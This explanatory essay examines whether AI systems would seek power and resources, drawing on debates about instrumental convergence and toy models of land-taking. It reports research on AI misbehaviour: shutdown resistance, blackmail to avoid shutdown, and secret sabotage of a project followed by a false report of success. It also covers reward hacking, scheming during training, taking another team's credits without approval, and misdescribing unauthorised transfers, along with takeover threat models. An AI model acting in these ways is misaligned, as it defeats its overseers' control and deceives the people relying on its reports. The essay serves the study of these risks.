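LeCun claimed in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If so, a machine that sought land only as a means to another goal would not try very hard to get it.

But people sometimes pursue a means to an end as hard as anything they want for its own sake. Someone with type 1 diabetes wants insulin only to stay alive and well, yet would go to great lengths to get more if their supply were running out.

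The strength of such a motive depends on how much the agent values the goal and how much the means helps. Suppose a goal is worth 100 to an agent and a resource would raise its chance of success from 10% to 90%. The agent should be willing to give up anything worth less than 80 to get the resource. If its chance were already 89% without the resource, the resource would be worth only 1. LeCun's claim is often true in practice because most means have good substitutes, but it fails when an agent badly needs one particular thing.

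LeCun's own account of the law also counts against the claim that instrumental goals are always much weaker than built-in ones. He said in the same exchange that laws give people instrumental subgoals such as "don't steal", which they follow to avoid punishment. If these subgoals were so weak, the threat of prison would do little to restrain greed or anger.

People often fail to take the steps needed to reach a goal they care about, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and stops within a month. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists sticking to a plan among the things an AI would need to do to seize power. An AI that kept to its plans better than people do would have stronger instrumental motives in practice, even if it wanted nothing more strongly than they do.

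### The risk of retaliation

Zador points out that people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them. They might also retaliate against one that took their property, just as someone who ploughs up a neighbour's field can expect a lawsuit or even violence. This is a good reason to expect a machine to trade with rivals of similar strength rather than rob them.

Zador's deterrent protects only those who can retaliate, though. Gorillas have no legal recourse against a logging company, and an elephant that tramples a farmer's maize usually makes things worse for elephants. Russell's gorilla problem concerns machines much more capable than people, and the deterrent would be weakest against such machines.

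Carlsmith says that before seizing power, an AI would have to weigh how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way and how well off it would be if it didn't try. He compares the AI to an employee who is thinking of hacking the company's payment system. An employee who is well paid, dislikes stealing and would probably get caught has several reasons not to do it.

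Most of those reasons disappear if an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. It would then be unlikely to fail and could probably find a method that its scruples allow, so even a slight preference for power would be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks an AI could plausibly gain such an advantage if AI progress were very fast, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, partly because other capable AI systems would be there to obstruct it.

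Fear of retaliation can also be a reason to attack. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with an insecure hold on power might kill most people because they still threatened it. A less powerful AI might therefore kill more people than a very powerful one. But sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

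1. Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument that power-seeking AI could end in catastrophe depends on the third claim, which evidence for the first does not establish. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The guarantee rules out fear of retaliation as the reason for this restraint.

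An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* illustrates this with a group of friends ordering a pizza, who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing the others' power. This changes if they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Land is usually more like the second case, because a field covered in solar panels can't also be used to grow wheat.

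The bank example shows that having a use for money isn't enough to make someone steal it, but it doesn't show that an AI would have Thorstad's scruples. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that many arguments assume an AI is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons not to. That is a fair criticism of some thought experiments, but an agent can understand a reason without caring about it. A con artist, for example, understands that the victim will mind. Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions, and says that people who expect catastrophe still have to show that an AI would lack the motivation.

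The human record is less reassuring than the bank example. Most people who would never rob a bank will eat chicken raised on soy from cleared forest, because the scruples that protect people from one another protect wild animals much less. Humans also displaced most large mammals without anyone needing to seek control of the world, as millions of people each took a field or a few trees. Many AI systems with modest aims might together displace people in a similar way, even if none of them sought power on the scale that Thorstad's third claim describes.

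### Many values at once

Heylighen argues that having many values makes an agent less extreme. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers their diet once the hunger eases. A plan that looks excellent by one standard usually looks bad by several others, so competing values tend to limit how far the agent pursues it.

Heylighen also thinks that an agent with one overriding goal could not be very intelligent in the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and much else. It would also have to consider how its solutions affect one another, since replacing wood with metal stops the termites but brings rust. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. He concludes that such an AI would be astronomically unlikely to gain enough power to exterminate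 humanity.

That is a good argument against an agent that works out a perfect plan, but an agent can take a lot of land with a rough one. The people who drained the English Fens did not first work out everything that might go wrong with a wheat crop. Spare resources are a common way to deal with unforeseen problems. For example, a full barn is useful whether drought or beetles ruin the next harvest.

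Humans are also Heylighen's main example of agents with many competing values, yet they displaced most large wild animals. Having many values protects others only if some of those values concern them and are strong enough.

### How much land would it take?

A small model shows how much the weight matters. Suppose an agent gains √*x* from *x* units of land. It uses the best opportunities first, so the first unit adds 1 and the hundredth adds only about 0.05. The agent also counts a cost of *w* for each unit it takes, because someone else loses it. Its overall result is

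$$\sqrt{x} - wx.$$

It does best to keep taking land until the gain from a little more just equals the cost:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = w, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1}{4w^2}.$$

If there are 100 units of land, an agent with a weight of 0.5 takes 1 unit and leaves 99. With a weight of 0.1 it takes 25, and with a weight of 0.05 it takes all 100. Halving the weight quadruples the land the agent wants.

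The agent that takes everything still gives some weight to harm to the people it displaces. It counts that harm as 5, half of the 10 it gains from the land.

Greater ability has a similar effect to a lower weight. Suppose the agent learns to get ten times as much out of any area, so that it gains 10√*x*. It then wants 25/*w*² units of land, which is 100 units when *w* is 0.5. The considerate agent that took 1 unit now takes all 100 units, although it cares about others as much as before.

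Thorstad calls the two routes to this result "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives human disempowerment far too little weight, and "rapid swamping", in which it values what it could achieve so highly that this outweighs the harm. Thorstad does not think anyone has shown that either is likely. An AI could have the wrong goals and hardly be dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalued people drinking green tea.

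The exact figures depend on the square root, which is an arbitrary choice. If the gain were the natural logarithm of 1 + *x*, the agent with a weight of 0.05 would take 19 units instead of 100. The model also leaves out retaliation, and it can't be used to predict what weight a real AI system would give to people, which depends on the system's training.

### Goals that can be finished

The result changes if the agent can finish its goal. Suppose it needs a total gain of 2 and has no use for more. It can get that from 4 units of land, so it never takes a fifth, even if it gives other people no weight. If it learns to get ten times as much from the same area, it needs only 0.04 units.

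| Weight on others | Land taken for an endless goal | The same, with ten times the ability | Land taken for a goal that ends at 2 | The same, with ten times the ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |

Greater ability therefore makes one kind of agent take more land and the other take less. Farming shows some of both effects, since higher yields reduced the land needed per meal but total farmland still grew.

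An agent with a limited goal might still want more land to be certain of success. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip but takes over the world to be extra sure that it has done so. In the model, suppose that 4 units give the agent a 99.9% chance of finishing and that all 100 would raise this to 99.99%. If it cares about nobody else, it takes all 100. But the other 96 units add only 0.0018 to its expected gain, so a concern for others weighted at 0.00002 per unit is enough to stop it taking all of them, much less than would be needed if its goal had no limit.

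*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous, gives reasons to doubt that an AI would stay content with enough. The easiest course for an easygoing AI might be to build a helper that is not easygoing. And if an AI ran off to live in the woods with a small solar panel, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build a new one. The essay also argues that if training gave an AI a hundred different wants, at least one of them would probably always benefit from more energy.

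The last of these points seems the strongest, because an AI with one unlimited goal would always have a use for more energy, even if its other ninety-nine goals were limited. But whether it would take that energy from others, or let a helper do so, depends on how much it cares about them.

### What humans have left alone

People have sometimes chosen not to take all they could. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1986 season, partly because of public campaigns, and many humpback populations have since recovered well. But by then whalers had already killed most of the largest whales, and cheaper products had replaced nearly everything made from them, so most countries gave up very little. Norway never accepted the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting.

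Governments have also set aside about 17% of the world's land and 8% of its seas as protected areas. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that most countries' protected land was disproportionately high, steep and far from roads and cities, where few people would have wanted to farm anyway. In 2018 Kendall Jones and colleagues found that about a third of protected land was under intense pressure from things like roads, farms and towns.

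Some restraint has done people more harm. India's government protects the country's more than 3,000 wild tigers even though they kill dozens of people in a typical year. But most of the harm falls on the villagers who live beside the tigers, and they had little say in the decision.

An American case shows both the restraint and its limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. The government had already spent over $100 million on the project. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the following year, and its gates closed. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers.

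These cases partly support Thorstad and Heylighen, since people do weigh other species against their own interests. But most of the restraint came after people had already taken a great deal, or where they gave up little. We would expect roughly this from a very capable species that gives others a small weight.

### Would a little care be enough?

A small weight might still save people from extinction, even if it did not stop an AI from displacing them. Redwood Research estimates that an AI able to expand into space could keep humans alive using less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually have. Doing so would mainly mean a short delay to its expansion, so a tiny motive could be enough. Redwood says this could fail if the AI were very impatient, if several AIs were racing one another or if the AI never got round to something so minor. It very roughly guesses that a takeover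 by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

MIRI replies that an AI might not spare humans even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, but that does not mean he will give a stranger $77. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, and an AI that did not care about Earth would have no reason to let that sunlight through. Redwood agrees that people would die if the AI had no motive to spare them, but disagrees with MIRI about whether an AI would have the right kind of small motive.

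Trade would not necessarily protect people either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but that does not guarantee that people's work would be worth more to an AI than the land they live on. Horses were in a similar position when tractors and cars arrived, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful are there because some people like them.

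An agent with a slight liking for people may still leave them only a remnant. Suppose the agent in the model places no value on sparing the first 99 units it could take from people, but values sparing the last one at 0.06. Taking that last unit would add only about 0.05 to its gain, so it takes 99 and stops. People have often treated wild animals similarly, paying little attention to a decline until only a few hundred were left. Redwood notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

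An AI's other preferences can also distort how it acts on a small liking for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that even keen conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them first. People are very fond of dogs and keep hundreds of millions of them, but they have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

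## What motives does training give AI systems?

How much an AI would take from people depends heavily on how much it values their interests, which in current systems is a result of training. The evolved-drives argument holds only if ordinary training doesn't usually produce drives to reproduce, dominate and acquire. But a model could copy these drives from human text, or develop them because they help it score well in training. Leading AI companies also try to shape their models' character directly.

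### What training selects

Natural selection and training both try out variations and keep what does well. They differ in what "doing well" means and in who decides.

| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What varies? | Genes, through mutation and mixing | The model's parameters, through small calculated adjustments | The model's attempts at a task |
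| What counts as doing well? | Leaving offspring | Predicting the next bit of text | Earning a high reward |
| Who sets the standard? | Nobody | Developers, who choose the text | Developers, who choose the grader |
| What carries over? | The genes of organisms that reproduce | Parameters that predict better | Parameters that make high-scoring attempts more likely |

The grader is the program or model that scores the attempts.

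The mathematics of selection and reinforcement learning can be very similar. Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population in variant *i*, *f*ᵢ is how well that variant does, and *f̄* is the population average. Variants that do better than average become more common. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some forms of reinforcement learning follow an equation of this kind, with possible actions in place of organisms and the actions' value in place of offspring.

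Suppose a model solves coding problems carefully 90% of the time and takes a shortcut the other 10%. Careful attempts earn an average reward of 0.5 because some of them fail, while the shortcut always earns 1 because it passes the tests without solving the problem. The overall average is 0.55, which is 0.45 less than the shortcut earns, so the shortcut's share starts to grow at a rate of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. After ten units of training time, the shortcut makes up 94% of attempts. If the developers had written tests that gave the shortcut no reward, its share would have fallen below 0.1% instead.

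Training's resemblance to natural selection doesn't imply that a model will end up with an animal's drives. Natural selection always favors traits that lead to more offspring, which is why hunger and sexual desire are so widespread. Developers can choose what training favors, although they sometimes choose badly.

A model's starting point also matters, because under the equation an action with a share of zero never spreads, however well it would score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some kinds of cheating that would have scored well, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

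### Motives learned from human text

A language model has to learn a lot about what people want to predict what they write. Heylighen thinks machines can learn human values only in this indirect way, because people have too many values, and are unaware of too many of them, to write them all down. Even someone buying a household appliance weighs its price, safety, looks and reliability, but could not say exactly how much each one counts. On Heylighen's account, a language model learns values and knowledge from the same text, so Bostrom's claim that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal does not apply to it.

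As Drexler points out, the same text could pass on ambition. A model might acquire something like the evolved drives of the people who wrote the text, just as an adopted child can pick up a family's fear of debt without sharing its genes. If so, AI systems could have some of the motives that critics of the gorilla comparison say they lack, even if premise 3 is true.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" (quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology*). He rejects the assumption that an AI must pursue a single narrow goal.

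Amodei does not find this entirely reassuring. He thinks a model could pick up power-seeking from a character in its training text and be power-hungry the way some people simply like the idea of being an evil mastermind. Stories about AI rebellion might lead a model to expect that it will rebel. A model might also take moral ideas to extremes and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals and have driven some species to extinction.

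Experiments show that text can affect a model's conduct in roughly this way. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported pretraining fairly small language models on different amounts of text about AI. The models chose harmful actions more often when documents about badly behaved AI were added, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Some of the effect remained after further training.

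Later training can also bring out an unpleasant character by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including some that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained it to discuss power. A team at OpenAI found that this kind of training strengthened a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when the model processed quotations from villains.

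These results support Amodei's worry more than Heylighen's optimism. But a model can imitate a nurse as well as a tyrant, and the results with well-behaved AI suggest that developers can influence which it resembles. A model's writing about enslaving people is also weak evidence of what it would do with a budget and web access.

Imitation may matter less the more reinforcement learning a model gets. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* suggests that a little reinforcement learning might mostly select among the human-like characters a model already knows, for example by making the model more careful or more deferential. With a lot of reinforcement learning, the model moves towards whatever earns reward, even if no human character would behave that way.

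### Learning to please the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning might aim for the grader's approval instead of the result its developers wanted. This motive, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a model that aims to write good code and one that aims for a good grade will both write good code when the grader rewards it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

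To give a model a new belief, Højmark and colleagues trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI systems behave, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because the model might have recognised it as a test.

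They then gave each version a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's choices depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often explained them that way in its written reasoning.

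Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided increasingly with the grader when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leaders. When only users and leaders disagreed, training made little difference. The researchers also trained three other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each one was trying to please.

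This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more of a reward-seeker, at least on coding tasks, but the same may not be true of models in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 almost certainly had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems often do unintended things to score well, such as writing test answers into their code, but do not yet pursue high scores consistently.

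Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence in AI can serve whatever goals we set for it. But nobody gave o3 the goal of pleasing its grader even if it had to break its promises, and o3 did not inherit that goal through evolution. So training can produce a motive that developers did not intend.

But wanting a high score is very different from wanting land. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize control of the process that produces its reward, and a capable model might well want resources for that. How much it wanted would depend partly on whether its score had a maximum, since a model that had already reached the maximum might have nothing more to gain except certainty about its score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reward-seeking motives as somewhat easier to control than most, because the model will probably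 keep doing what developers reward.

### Why varied training may favour broad strategies

Developers train models on many kinds of task so that they can handle new ones. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on a range of models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

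Training on more tasks can favor a broad strategy over habits that each work on only one task, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model gets 1,000 lessons in total and can learn either such habits or the broad strategy of working out what the grader wants. A lesson in the broad strategy also helps on every other task, but only a tenth as much. With one task, both approaches get the benefit of all 1,000 lessons. With 100 tasks of ten lessons each, a habit that works on one task gets the benefit of only ten lessons. On that same task, the broad strategy gets the benefit of those ten plus a tenth of the other 990, or 109 in total.

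*Physics of RL* works this out in more detail with a simulated model. Reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough, the strategy gave some advantage in skill, and that skill carried over well between tasks. Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, as the essay notes. For example, it assumes that when a model gets better at a task in the ordinary way, it does not also get better at doing that task while thinking about the grader.

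The same reasoning could apply to seeking power, as *Physics of RL* notes in passing. Amodei describes a pessimistic argument that if developers train a model on many ambitious tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, the model might generalise the lesson. It would then either have a lasting tendency to seek power or reason for each new task that it should seek power. Amodei thinks this could happen but objects to calling it inevitable.

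If training did turn an instrumental goal into a motive, it would have done roughly what evolution did when it made people want food for its own sake. A model might then pursue resources that had helped it score well, even when they no longer helped. The distinction between the two readings of the human case would therefore matter less for AI.

Varied training favours any skill or habit that helps across many tasks, including arithmetic, checking one's work and following instructions. Whether it favours taking resources depends on how often taking them raises the score. A coding exercise usually comes with a fixed amount of computing power and nobody to take more from, so a model would learn little there about encroaching on others. It could learn much more from practising running a business against competitors, particularly if the score depended only on profit.

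### Training against power-seeking

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith identifies a stronger form of the evolved-drives argument: developers can train against power-seeking, whereas evolution never selected against it. Early humans did not have more offspring if they left enough land for the mammoths, but a developer can give a low score to any attempt at a task in which an agent takes more than it needs. So even if ordinary training tended to make models acquisitive, deliberate training might correct this.

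AI companies have started to write down how a model should behave, then train it on examples of that behaviour or score its answers against the description. OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, told models not to pursue survival, avoid shutdown or accumulate computing power, data or other resources as ends in themselves. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

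A rule against wanting resources as ends in themselves mostly targets something like an evolved drive. An agent could obey it and still gather far too many resources as a means to its task, so OpenAI also asked models to keep to an agreed scope and limit their side effects. No company has much experience of how such rules work in agents that could displace anyone. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its guidance for models no more than three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects to make important changes to its own. Forethought still expects the behaviour that companies choose now to strongly influence later, more powerful models.

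There is some evidence that this kind of training also works in situations it doesn't cover. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields like health and education. The models improved on most of more than 50 tests of good behaviour, including tests in fields outside their training, and the gains held up when people tried to push the models into behaving badly. Reinforcement learning can evidently make better motives spread from one task to another, as it can with reward-seeking.

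Selective breeding for behaviour can also change the feelings behind it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking people's hands. The foxes also became less fearful, and after 12 generations their stress hormone levels were about half those of ordinary farm foxes.

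### Behaviour is easier to score than motive

The foxes did not know that they were in an experiment or that the tame ones would be allowed to breed, but current language models often recognise when someone is testing them. Developers can score what a model does but cannot directly see why, so a model could learn to leave resources alone during training without caring whether anyone else needs them.

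*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several motives that could each lead a model to score very well in training. For example, a model that has the chance to take over another team's computers during training might leave them alone because it wants a good grade. It might instead have picked up a collection of separate habits, including leaving other people's computers alone. Or it might want something it can achieve only after training, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and behave well until people give it more freedom. The essay calls this last kind of model a schemer and predicts that it would seek power later, because power would help with almost any long-term goal.

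If all three models get the same score, more training of the same kind won't remove the schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives one reason to think that scheming might fade anyway. A schemer has to keep in mind that it is only behaving well for now. It never acts on that thought in training, so the thought might disappear and leave a model that only wants to score well. But a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training has many ways to produce a schemer.

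A motive can also be worse or better than the behaviour suggests. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When they repeated the training with a line in the instructions that permitted cheating, the model still cheated almost every time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The two models did nearly the same thing in training and earned nearly the same reward, so the difference in their other behaviour presumably arose because only one had learned to see itself as breaking the rules.

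*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues from the same kind of evidence that developers may be able to give a model good motives even in environments that reward greed, because training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions. That hope is reasonable, but for the same reason, a model could also develop bad motives in environments that reward only restraint.

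Developers have some ways to check a model's motives. One is to credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model motivated only by reward should accept, which reveals its motive. A schemer that cares about being released would refuse, as a well-meaning model would, so the test detects only the reward-seeking model, which is less dangerous than the schemer.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the pattern was affecting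 what it did.

Such tools can show that a model is thinking about its grader, but finding out why it seeks the grader's approval is much harder. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A model of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it.

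## What have AI agents done when more access or resources would help them?

Researchers can learn little about a model's motives from good behaviour in training, so they have put trained models in situations where staying switched on, or getting more money or access, would help them. There are three main explanations when an agent takes more money or access than it should. The agent may be using the extra resources only to complete its assigned task. It may be copying a pattern from human text, such as stories in which AI turns on its makers. Or it may have a lasting motive of its own, such as a wish to survive, that it brings to every task.

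The explanations can overlap, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should reduce the behaviour? | What should make little difference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A means to the task | Making the extra access useless for the task | How dramatic the situation is |
| A pattern copied from human text | Removing anything that resembles a story about rogue AI | Whether the access would really help |
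| A lasting motive of its own | A stronger motive, such as obeying clear instructions | Whether the task is finished |

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models largely to their "talent for narrative continuation". He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who points out that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will write declarations of undying love in a romance novel.

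If so, the behaviour would be less sinister but could still be harmful. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories?* suggests that a model could learn the rogue-AI pattern from fiction and then act on it in a real situation. There is some support for this in experiments by Tice and colleagues, where extra documents about badly behaved AI made models choose harmful actions more often.

### Models told that they would be shut down

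In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

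Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that shutting down took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test from July 2025, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the instructions:

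| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutting down takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after they wipe it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at a file first, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. When Google DeepMind tested o3 and o4-mini with its clearest instructions, neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

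These results fit the task explanation best. Gemini complied when shutting down no longer interfered with the maths, or when the instructions clearly gave the maths lower priority. If it had a strong wish to survive, we would expect it to resist shutdown even after the maths was done, or when it learned that it was about to be wiped. LeCun made much the same point about the coffee robot after it has delivered its cup.

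The copying explanation fits the results less well. Fiction often features an AI that learns it is about to be wiped and replaced, yet adding this threat to the test produced no resistance. But the models did partly treat the test as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini ignored an advance warning to comply, its output raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

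Google DeepMind acknowledges that these models could still have a weak wish to survive, which clear instructions override. Thorstad notes that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions, and that the test involved no significant harm to anyone. Nobody has a good explanation for Grok 4's resistance.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the clearer instructions had not removed the instrumental reasoning, and showed only that the model gave more weight to following instructions. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task is "narrow" instrumental convergence, and that the test was no longer evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter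 saw no real difference, arguing that a model that reasoned further would conclude that staying on helps with almost any task.

An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its current task is enough to show that a machine can do so without a survival instinct, as Russell argued. But it would do less to stay on than an agent that tries to keep running indefinitely, because it has no use for a second power supply after it finishes its maths.

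### Scenarios with a plot

In a better-known test from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for other failures in newer models and found several. In one scenario, the model is an AI company's main research agent on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent finds old messages showing that it had objected to this on welfare grounds and that the project lead had responded by restricting what it could post.

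Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it ensured the training run would have no effect, reported a success and admitted the truth only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run, and the other ten models never did in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

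The task explanation doesn't fit this case, because the agent was undermining its task. Copying is quite plausible, since the conscientious employee silenced by a boss is a familiar character. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but we can't conclude much from such a small difference.

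A trained concern for welfare could also explain why so many models intervened openly. Such a concern would be the system's own motive, but not one that evolution gave humans for getting more food or land. None of the agents was trying to get more resources for itself.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when the service's budget ran short. It could cut the service's costs and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. In other jobs, the shortcut was to use an account with more privileges, or to disable a control that was about to shut down the agent's machine.

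The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on the conditions, each of which the researchers tested in 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Forbidden | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
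| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that allowed the shortcut. An agent with a lasting wish for credits or privileges should still want them when they don't help with the job, but the models almost never took them in that case. This is good evidence that when they did take them, it was because they were useful. Raising the stakes made no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that the models were responding to a dramatic story.

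The records of individual runs also mostly support the task explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 83 runs in which the agent clearly took the shortcut to get the job done, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. When the official route could not cover a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

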